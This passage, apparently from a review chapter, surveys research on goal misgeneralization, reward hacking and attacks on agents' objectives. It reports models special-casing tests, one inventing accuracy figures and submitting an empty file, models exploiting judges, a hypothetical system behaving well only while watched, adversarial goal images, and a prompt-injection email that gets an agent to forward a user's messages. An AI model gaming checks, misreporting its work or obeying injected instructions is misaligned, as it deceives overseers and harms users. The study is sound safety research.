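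Nine of these trials show that a robot can perceive objects accurately and still pursue the wrong goal. The researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot adjusted to the shift but accurately followed the wrong object, the one now in the target's old place. The equivalent in the mug task would be swapping the mug with a glass and having the robot carefully deliver the glass.

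*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) found both kinds of shortcut among six VLAs. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, three models went to the location of the scene's old task. π0 and π0-FAST instead went to where the requested object had been in training, as π0.5 usually did. The π0.5 result seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that the model falls back on the scene's old task. One possible reason is that many LIBERO-CF instructions name objects that were only in the background or missing from the fine-tuning data, so the model had learned no movement for them.

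Zhang and colleagues also examined how the words of an instruction influence movement within π0.5. The words can mark the part of the image that shows the named object, which the movement-generating part of the model then reads, or they can affect the movement-generating part directly. In 200 trials with moved objects, the robot reached the right one 29 times when neither route was blocked. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In familiar scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes directed the robot to the same place.

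So π0.5 had learned both the intended connection between words and objects and a shortcut, and it usually relied on the shortcut. A test in the original scenes could not have revealed this.

### Photographs taken in daylight

The same reasoning applies to success examples. Suppose a person took all 80 photographs of the mug on its coaster in daylight. Recursive classification divides how often a scene appears in the photographs by how often it appears in the robot's record, so what the robot learns about evenings depends on when it practised.

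| Scene | Reward if half the practice was in the evening | Reward if all practice was in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster, daylight | 1 / 0.05 = 20 | 1 / 0.10 = 10 |
| Mug on coaster, evening | 0 / 0.05 = 0 | 0 / 0, undefined |
| Mug off coaster, any light | 0 | 0, or undefined in the evening |

These figures assume that the mug was on the coaster in a tenth of the record, at any time of day. If the robot also practiced in the evening, the data imply that a delivered mug is worthless after dark. A patient robot would then have reason to wait until morning, or to turn on a lamp if lamplight looked enough like daylight. If the robot practiced only in the daytime, the data imply nothing about evenings, so it may or may not do the right thing then. Adding evening practice without evening photographs can therefore make matters worse, because brightness then helps distinguish the photographs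 from everything else.

Image classifiers do pick up regularities of this kind. Shah and colleagues describe one that other researchers trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. The wolf pictures always had snow in them, and the classifier labeled an animal a wolf if there was snow. Another, meant to detect skin cancer, was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A success classifier for the mug could fail in the same way.

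Example-based agents can sometimes ignore irrelevant differences. Some of the agents described earlier reached for objects of changing size, and others closed a drawer in a new position. But in those cases, the examples or the agent's practice already varied.

A learner may not recover the goal even if it sees which options the person rejected. In a made-up case from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns from Alice's past flight bookings. Her real preferences give a flight −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant instead learns weights of +1, −5 and +2.

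| Flight offered | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, no stops, night (Alice's choice) | −7 − 3 = −10 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −4 − 5 − 3 = −12 | 4 − 5 + 2 = 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −8 − 5 = −13 | 8 − 5 = 3 |

Both sets of weights explain her choice and the other booking in the example. But when two non-stop flights are on offer, the assistant will pick the expensive night flight. The photographs of the mug contain less information than the bookings because they don't show any rejected outcomes.

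### Words that change what a reward teaches

Developers can influence which goal a language model learns by changing the instructions in its training prompts, even if the rewards stay the same. In a technique called inoculation prompting, if training rewards an undesirable behaviour along with a useful one, developers explicitly ask for the undesirable behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

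*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) gives a simple mathematical account of why this might work. Suppose graders tend to reward flattery, and training pushes a model's level of flattery to 0.9. Without an instruction to flatter, the model starts at 0.1, so training has to raise the level by 0.8, and much of that increase may persist. If the instruction "flatter the user" already brings the model to 0.9, training has nothing to add, and the model returns to about 0.1 once the instruction is removed.

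The useful behaviour must still carry over to prompts without the request to flatter. Suppose the request doesn't affect how often the model answers correctly, and training raises this rate from 0.4 to 0.9. Without the request, the rate stays at 0.9 if the whole increase carries over, but is only 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 if a fifth of it does. The technique therefore works best when the instruction brings out only the bad behaviour and training generalizes well from one prompt to another.

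A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), shows a limit. It trained models to write insecure code, which can make them malicious on unrelated subjects too, while telling each model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards the models weren't broadly malicious by default, but they had learned the behaviour and tied it to certain words. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code," did so to some degree.

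A learner changes mainly to account for what its inputs don't already explain. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the instruction gets little influence if the scene already predicts the movement. Similarly, training on flattery changes a model's default behaviour little if the instruction already predicts the flattery. So adding a second specification can change what an agent learns from the first, for better or worse.

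A model can fail to follow a correct instruction if the examples given with it share an accidental pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a written description of a task and ten worked examples. The task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, after asking for any unknown values. Every example happened to contain two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has none, the model asked "What's 6?" The instruction covered this case correctly, but the model followed the pattern in the examples. Gopher is an old model, and a current one would probably not make this particular mistake.

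### Which remedies work?

For robots that follow instructions in words, simply giving the words more weight has a drawback. Lian and colleagues' method favours movements that make the instruction easier to infer than it would be from the image alone. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with its own alternative, which first trains the movement-generating part on images without words and adds the instructions later. The table shows average success on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO.

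| Model | Objects swapped, same instruction | New object requested, same scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, best version | 27% | 28% |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 with new requests but worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relied too much on the words and too little on the image. That would fit the finding that words can select a movement regardless of the scene. APT avoided this trade-off, but even its best version failed nearly three quarters of the time.

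Adjusting a robot's movements while it is running can help it follow instructions without further demonstrations. Fang and colleagues predict one movement from the image and instruction and another from the image alone, then exaggerate the difference. For example, the prediction from the image alone might be to move 10 centimetres left, towards the familiar mug. If adding "pick up the bowl" reduces this to 4 centimetres, the instruction has shifted the movement 6 centimetres to the right. Doubling that shift moves the arm 2 centimetres right, towards the bowl. When a separate model made the image-only prediction, this method raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%.

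Zhang and colleagues object that this strengthens every effect of the words, including the shortcut that bypasses the image. Their version strengthens only the effect that passes through the image and suppresses the shortcut. On a set of tasks with moved objects, the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Counterfactual demonstrations address the cause more directly. Chen and colleagues added recordings in which the same instruction requires different movements because the scene differs, so the instruction alone no longer determines what to do. With π0.5, average success after swapping objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success with objects in unfamiliar positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40, with 400 demonstrations in each case. Adding more of the original kind of data didn't close the gap.

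However, the variation has to be visible. When the researchers mirrored some scenes from front to back, the required movements changed but the images looked much the same. Success on ordinary tasks dropped from 94% to 24% because the robot couldn't reliably tell which movement a scene required.

Varied training and counterfactual demonstrations rule out some of the goals that fit the original training by adding situations where those goals fail. Combining several kinds of specification can also rule out goals, but only if at least one kind distinguishes between goals that the others do not. For example, if every photograph shows a coaster at the table's right-hand edge, the word "coaster" could distinguish the object from its location for a robot that already knows what coasters are. However, the experiments with VLAs suggest that narrow training can override such knowledge. *Reinforcement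 Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model to assess an agent's policy and suggest changes to its training.

An agent could also keep track of several goals that fit its training and ask a person when they call for different actions. A robot that kept both "coaster" and "right-hand edge" as possible goals would ask as soon as somebody moved the coaster. Shah and colleagues discuss this option and warn that an agent that acts only when an action satisfies all its candidate goals may be too cautious to be useful. With 90 combinations of mug and coaster unseen in training, almost any action would conflict with some goal that fits the training.

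Shah and colleagues describe a case that is especially hard to rule out, in which a capable system pursues an unintended goal but behaves well because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. In training it acts exactly like the intended system, and new situations won't expose it if it can tell that people are still watching. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest examining a system's internal computations as well as its behaviour, though they note that it might learn to hide its goal from those methods too.

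## Can the agent satisfy the specification without doing the task?

An agent can often satisfy its specification without doing the task, which many researchers call reward hacking. Unlike misgeneralization, reward hacking can develop in the situations the agent trains in, while the score is rising and training seems to be going well.

### How practice finds a classifier's errors

The simplest way to turn success photographs into a reward is to train a success classifier once and then keep it fixed. At every step the robot receives a reward of log p, where p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the current image shows success. An image rated 0.99 gives a reward of −0.01, while one rated 0.01 gives −4.6.

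Suppose the classifier mistakes one failure in a thousand for a success, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary test. The mug-pushing robot took about 6,200 steps in its 90 minutes of practice, so it would encounter about six of these errors by chance. It might not yet have pushed the mug onto the coaster, in which case the errors would be its only high rewards, and training would make the movements that led to them more frequent.

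The classifier also needs examples of failure, which somebody has to choose. If they all show the mug elsewhere on the table, training doesn't determine how the classifier should rate an image in which the gripper covers the coaster. Singh and colleagues conclude that only a set of failures covering everything the robot could reach would rule out this kind of exploitation, but nobody can collect such a set in advance.

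Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, use the states the robot visits as examples of failure. In each round of their method, VICE, the robot acts under its current policy, the program retrains the classifier to tell the success examples from the states the robot has just visited, and then the policy trains on the new classifier's ratings. If the robot finds a posture that the classifier wrongly rates as a success, that posture soon becomes common among the failure examples and its rating drops.

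In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal three metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with a fixed classifier, 1.61 with the true yes-or-no reward, and 0.64 with VICE. VICE probably did better than the true reward because its ratings rose gradually as the robot got closer, so the robot could learn from them before it reached the goal. VICE also beat the fixed classifier at pushing an object and at navigating a maze.

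The weakness of VICE is that it labels every state the robot visits as a failure, including real successes. AGILE had the same problem, which is why it discarded its highest-ranked scenes. Fu and colleagues build a partial correction into the classifier's formula:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here D is the classifier's output, p is the learned success score and π is the policy's probability of taking the action. When the robot's successes look just like the examples, the classifier's best output is 0.5 for both. That makes p equal to π, so in theory successes keep a nonzero score.

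In practice this takes a lot of examples. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000. A network can memorize 80 photographs, and it may then reject a mug that the robot has just delivered because the new image isn't one of the 80.

### Asking about the most convincing images

To address this, Singh and colleagues had the robot show a person an image at fixed intervals and ask whether it showed success. The robot chose the image that the classifier had rated highest since the last question. They also tried asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, a common choice in this kind of learning, but it didn't work well. The robot exploits images that the classifier confidently accepts, so it is more useful to ask about those.

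When the questions were combined with VICE, a "no" added nothing because the program already counted the image as a failure, but a "yes" added one of the robot's own successes to the examples, which partly made up for VICE's mislabelling of successes as failures.

They tested this on a real robot arm with three tasks, which were pushing the mug, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. Each task came with 80 photographs, and the robot asked 25 questions about the mug, 50 about the cloth and 75 about the book. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded in ten trials.

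| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

VICE alone's 0% on the real robot may be partly bad luck, since there were only ten trials and it learned to push a mug in all five simulated runs. The advantage of combining the two is more convincing, because the combination also did best or roughly tied for best on all three simulated tasks.

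The shelf had several empty slots, and the photographs showed books in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started. With a single goal photograph, it would always have headed for the slot in the picture. The classifier can therefore express the goal "any empty slot", but somebody has to keep correcting it.

A hand-written reward also failed on the cloth task. For comparison, the researchers rewarded a robot for moving its gripper close to a target position, and gave its policy only the gripper's position as input. The gripper went straight to the right place, but the cloth didn't drape over the box. The reward was easy to write because it needed no camera, but that also meant it included no information about the cloth.

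### Why false positives do more harm

A classifier can accept a failure (a false positive) or reject a success (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) argues that false positives are usually worse. A false positive gives the agent a reason to return to the wrong state, whereas an agent that misses a reward because of a false negative can still learn as long as it is sometimes rewarded for other successes.

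Successes are also rare early on, so even a small false positive rate can produce more undeserved rewards than deserved ones. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in 100 of 10,000 images. A classifier that misses half the successes but accepts no failures gives 50 rewards, all deserved, while one that catches every success but accepts 5% of the failures gives 100 deserved rewards and 495 undeserved ones.

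Lin and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping some of the rewards given to a simulated arm that had to reach a point. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as it was rewarded more often without reaching the point.

They therefore proposed a reward with no false positives: the robot gets it only if its camera image exactly matches the goal image. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so the robot would learn nothing from this reward alone. Hindsight relabelling solves this problem by treating an image the robot has just reached as the goal, which guarantees a match.

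The drawback is that the robot aims for one exact scene instead of the nearest acceptable one. If it can reach some acceptable scene in t steps, and moving between any two acceptable scenes takes at most d steps, it can reach the exact scene in at most t + d. With five steps to the edge of the coaster and two across it, the robot needs at most seven. In a simulated rope task, only this method and one given the rope's true position learned to a reasonable accuracy. Agents rewarded by learned similarity measures found images that scored well without reaching the goal.

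The robot in the flipping experiment had no way to cause a false positive deliberately, because the flips were random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on language models trained with automatic checkers, conclude that this matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. One model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. (Another model collapsed at 30%.)

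Checker errors are much more dangerous when the model can trigger them. A model trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" solved 0.6% of simple arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. When the same kind of trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

### When the formula is the scorer

A hand-written reward formula can be a poor measure of the task, even though it has no classifier for the agent to fool. Krakovna and colleagues' collection includes a boat-racing game whose designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. This is the same kind of loop as a robot pulling the mug back so that it can push it forward again.

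A robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching it. The arm turned the brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

A designer who knew about the loophole could fix either reward with a line or two of code, but loopholes are hard to notice before a learner exploits them.

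### Passing the tests

Developers now often train language models to write software by rewarding them for passing a test suite. Each test is an example outcome because it pairs an input with the result a correct program should produce. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests check that 3 and 5 give 5 and that 9 and 2 give 9. A program that contains only those two answers passes both tests but can't compare any other numbers.

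An agent can special-case the tests by writing code that recognizes the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is the same failure as fooling a success classifier, because the result satisfies the examples but lacks what they were supposed to have in common. Unlike a classifier, which can misjudge any image, a correctly written test is right about the case it covers, but it doesn't specify what the code should do in other cases.

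The gap between passing the tests and doing the task is often large. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks in a widely used software benchmark, repeated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Weak tests don't always teach a model to game them. In another experiment in the survey, weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

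METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, first looked for gaming by OpenAI's o3 in runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in three groups of tasks and found many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left no high score (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). METR later found cheating in 16% or more of successful runs on tasks that take people at least eight hours (*Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*). It has also gathered incidents from companies' private reports and from system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models (*June 2026 progress report*).

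Frequent cheating makes it hard to measure what a model can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. Estimates of how long a task it could handle, measured by the time a person would need, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

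*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic tasks that they could solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier and report its accuracy. Instead, it invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file as the classifier, which passed the automatic check. In 72% of the runs with exploits, the model openly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often as ordinary problem-solving.

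Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to files the task didn't need, cut exploits by nearly 90% without reducing the number of correct solutions. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) also found that difficulty matters. Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sealed environment that didn't contain the existing fixes. Nearly every model searched for an existing fix anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments where the answers were available by accident. That is plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to check it. Gui also counted as searching some actions that an honest programmer might take, such as listing the installed libraries.

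Telling a model not to cheat may not help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes results in which the rate of gaming was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the rate clearly did not fall.

### Judges of instructions

Models that judge whether a robot has followed an instruction can be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) shows how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 rated some real robot attempts. One robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down and got 5 out of 5. Another opened a drawer as instructed and got 2. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained on ratings from this kind of model collected high rewards in an assembly task that it never completed.

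Training with a judge can also reinforce the wrong behavior even as the robot's success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, using a vision-language reward model called Robometer. Success rose by 10 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed and opened a different drawer rose by 11. When trained on the true outcome, the arm's success rose by 14 points, and it opened the wrong drawer hardly more often than before.

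Their explanation uses a standard result about training with a penalty for straying from the starting policy. If r is the score of an attempt and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy changes how often each kind of outcome c occurs as follows:

$$p_{\text{new}}(c)\propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big]$$

So any outcome that scores well above average becomes more common, even if success scores higher. The table applies this with β = 0.5, giving each attempt the average score for its kind of outcome.

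| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 48% |

The actual shares after training were about 27% for the right drawer and 25% for the wrong one. The same thing happened when the researchers moved the policies to a real arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 8% before training and 10% after training on the true outcome.

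An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues suggest scoring the starting policy's attempts before any training, and checking whether wrong-object attempts score above the attempts they would replace. This check correctly predicted the direction of the effect in nine studies, seven of them in advance. They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, takes new pictures and has Robometer score those instead. In the new pictures, an arm that opened the wrong drawer appears to have done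 nothing, and training no longer encouraged the mistake.

Language models can exploit judges of written answers in much the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers of mathematical answers were more accurate than fixed rules on existing answers, but easier to exploit in training. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs ended up as "Thought process:".

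*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaw a model will find by multiplying how often the model produces a kind of junk answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% are of one kind and the judge accepts 61% of those, that kind earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A second kind that makes up 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The model should exploit the first kind sooner, although the second fools the judge more often.

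This held in all 12 of the main runs in which a model exploited the judge. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right about the flaw in only six. The researchers had to plant the junk answers in the model's earlier training, because the model otherwise produced them too rarely for exploitation to start in runs of this length. The result is therefore better evidence of which flaw a model exploits first than of how often exploitation occurs.

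Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward and divides by their spread. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Some training methods sample a group of answers to the same task, then weight each answer by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is accepted, its weight is 2.47. If six are accepted, each has a weight of 0.54. An undeserved reward therefore has much more influence when the model rarely gets a deserved one. This may be part of the reason models trained on software tests try to cheat mainly on hard tasks.

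A judge's overall accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it had been built from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. Judges can also become less reliable as the model they score improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

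Gaming is harder to tell from real improvement in open-ended writing. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the difference visible by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a test of health advice, a model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the judge without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

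A second judge can help detect gaming when nobody knows the training judge's bias in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from a different family to grade the same answers. If the training judge just scores answers too high, its scores should stay above the stronger judge's by about the same amount. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model being trained is probably learning to exploit the training judge's bias. The stronger judge also makes errors, so this pattern is evidence of gaming, not proof.

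### Can a policy game a score it never had?

In all these cases, the agent exploited whatever scored the outcome. A hand-written reward is itself the scorer, so its designer can close a loophole by correcting the formula. With photographs or words, a learned model usually does the scoring, so a better specification may not help. For example, the instruction "Open the middle drawer" was clear, but Robometer couldn't reliably identify which drawer it referred to.

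If gaming always exploits a scorer, a policy trained only by imitation should have nothing to game. The drawer experiment mostly supports this. Its starting policy, trained without a learned reward, opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts. A clumsy or misgeneralizing robot will also make this error, so the error alone is not a sign of gaming. The rise to 25% under a judge that rewarded opening the wrong drawer points to gaming.

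Lyu and colleagues' experiment separates the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning more cleanly. The more junk answers the researchers planted in the examples the model imitated, the more often it produced them. Reinforcement learning on hard problems with an easily fooled judge then turned some kinds of junk answer from a small minority into most of the output. This didn't happen on easy problems, although the model started with the same tendencies.

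Thaman found a similar pattern in two models trained from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rewards.

But a model can also learn to game tests by imitation, before it has received any reward of its own. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often three models exploited programming tests at different stages of training. The rate rose after they imitated a filtered set of solutions, and rose again after reinforcement learning. One model went from 4% at the start to 41% at the end. Another was at only 3% after imitation, but reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

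A system can also game a judge without changing any model's weights if it keeps whichever revisions score best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that adopted wording that its judge scored highly. Its pass rate on one measure rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no change in substance.

MIRI describes how such a habit can persist after the score that produced it is gone. An OpenAI reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on those scores mentioned these creatures more often. OpenAI then trained new models on some of those models' answers, and the new models picked up the habit by imitation.

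## Can an outsider change the objective?

How easily an outsider can change an agent's objective depends on how it was specified. An outsider can tamper with goal images or instructions in words every time the agent runs. If a reward function is used only in training, the outsider has to tamper with it before or during training.

### A goal image that looks the same

LeWorldModel predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts. It converts the current camera image and the goal image into codes of 192 numbers each. A planner uses the model to test many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final code is closest to the goal's code. Anyone who can change the goal's code can change the objective.

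Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, changed the objective by altering the goal image. In the main task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into the position the image shows. They chose a false goal with the block about 17 pixels to one side, in an image 224 pixels wide. They then adjusted the true goal image until its encoding was close to that of the false one, without changing any pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The altered image looks the same as the original, but planning success fell from 87.0% to 32.3%. Random noise of up to 8 levels had no effect.

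A simplified calculation shows why random noise has so little effect. Suppose a code were a sum in which each of the image's 50,176 pixels counted either for or against the block being further right. If each pixel changes by 4 levels in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically changes by 4 × √50,176 = 896. If somebody picks each pixel's direction so that all the changes push the sum the same way, it changes by 4 × 50,176 = 200,704, or 224 times as much. A real network is more complicated, but the measurements show a similar contrast. Random noise moved the code by at most 0.42, whereas making the block appear elsewhere required moving it by 7 to 18.

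The altered image mostly steered the planner toward the false goal rather than just making it fail. With changes of up to 8 levels, the block ended nearer the false goal than the true one in 65% of episodes, compared with 6% when the limit was one level. The planner's success rate at the true goal with the 8-level limit was 21.3%, close to the 18.3% it had when given a picture of the false goal.

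The same attack worked less well on one of the three other tasks.

| Task | Success with true goal image | Altered by up to 4 levels | Picture of the false goal | Random noise of up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 87.0% | 32.3% | 18.3% | 87.7% |
| Move between two rooms | 86.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 87.2% |
| Position an arm | 61.2% | 29.6% | 17.6% | 60.4% |
| Move a cube | 70.0% | 53.6% | 55.6% | 70.8% |

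The cube's code was as easy to change as the others. But in 73% of those episodes the cube started close enough to its goal that an agent that left it alone would succeed whatever the image showed.

The attacker needs the weights of the network that encodes the images, which are public for LeWorldModel. Bhosikar and colleagues altered digital files and used the simulator to draw the false scene. They haven't shown that an attacker could do the same with a printed photograph or a sticker on the table.

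LeWorldModel's built-in check wouldn't catch the altered goal. It compares each new camera image with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if they differ too much, but the model never predicts the goal image, so the check has nothing to compare it with. The researchers suggest smoothing images before use, comparing the goal image with the first camera image, or training the encoder on altered images. They didn't test any of these, and they warn that attackers who know about a detector can often get around it.

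### Attacks through the camera

An attacker can also leave the goal unchanged and alter what the agent sees while pursuing it. When Bhosikar and colleagues altered the camera images by up to 4 levels to make the block appear somewhere else, success on the pushing task fell to 35.3%. The built-in check caught any single altered image, but when every image was altered consistently, it caught only 42% to 59% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

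This route is open however a person specifies the task, since nearly every robot relies on vision. *AdvNav* (2026) describes an attack that changes the camera view, but not the instruction, of agents that navigate by following instructions in words. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, only the chance to feed the agent altered views and record its responses. However, the attack searches for the changes that disrupt navigation most, so it is designed to make the agent get lost rather than go somewhere the attacker has chosen.

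The earlier work on goal-conditioned agents also tried to make them fail. In *ReRoGCRL*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) attacked agents that received positions as numbers, not photographs. They noted that existing attacks relied on an agent's estimates of future reward, which are often inaccurate when the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Their attack instead pushed the policy's internal encoding of the state and goal towards the encoding of a very different pair.

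They tried it on four simulated robot-arm tasks, and in the main experiments altered only the observed state. For an agent trained with a standard algorithm, the average return fell from 29.9 to 1.9 on a reaching task and from 12.8 to 5.4 on a pushing task. Random noise lowered the reaching return only to 28.9. The reaching return hardly fell for an agent that had learned by imitating its own relabelled episodes, so the damage depends a good deal on how the agent was trained.

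Their defence was to include altered inputs in training. This raised the standard agent's return under attack from 1.9 to 27.7 at reaching and from 5.4 to 10.8 at pushing, but left it at zero on a puck-sliding task. A more advanced algorithm gained little at reaching and nothing at pushing. They also tried training the internal codes to reflect how similar two situations are. For the standard agent under attack at reaching, an existing method of this kind gave a return of 27.2, and their addition raised it to 29.9. So a defence for these agents has existed since 2023, but it doesn't work for every task or algorithm.

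### Text that the user didn't write

When the objective is given in words, an outsider usually adds an instruction and leaves the user's unchanged. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any file or web page it opens as one sequence of text. Labels can mark which part came from whom, but the labels are input too, and the model has to learn from training to give one part authority over another. Database software had a similar problem when it mixed commands with text typed by customers. Programmers solved it by sending the two separately, so the database never treats a customer's text as a command. They can't do quite the same with a language model, because it has to read an email to summarize it.

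An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of messages to some address. When the user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't have to know who the user is, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

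In the mug example, the equivalent would be a note on the table that reads "put the mug in the sink". A person would wonder who wrote it, but a robot whose planning model can read has the same difficulty as the email agent, because the note and the owner's request both reach it as words. A policy like π0.5, which often did a scene's familiar task when asked for a new one, would probably ignore the note, but only because words in general have too little effect on what it does. Better instruction-following could therefore make robots easier to hijack, unless they also learn whose instructions to follow.

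### How often prompt injection works

In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests that the models share some weakness in how they follow instructions. However, the organizers also released 95 attacks that worked on the Qwen model but didn't work on any of the closed models.

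Newer models do better. Gray Swan, the company that organizes these competitions, built a benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that transferred best. Anthropic reports the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

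Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models. Outsiders succeeded against it within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and against most of those models between 24% and 53% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the Claude models ran with some of Anthropic's general safety filters, while the others ran as their makers offer them, with or without extra safeguards.

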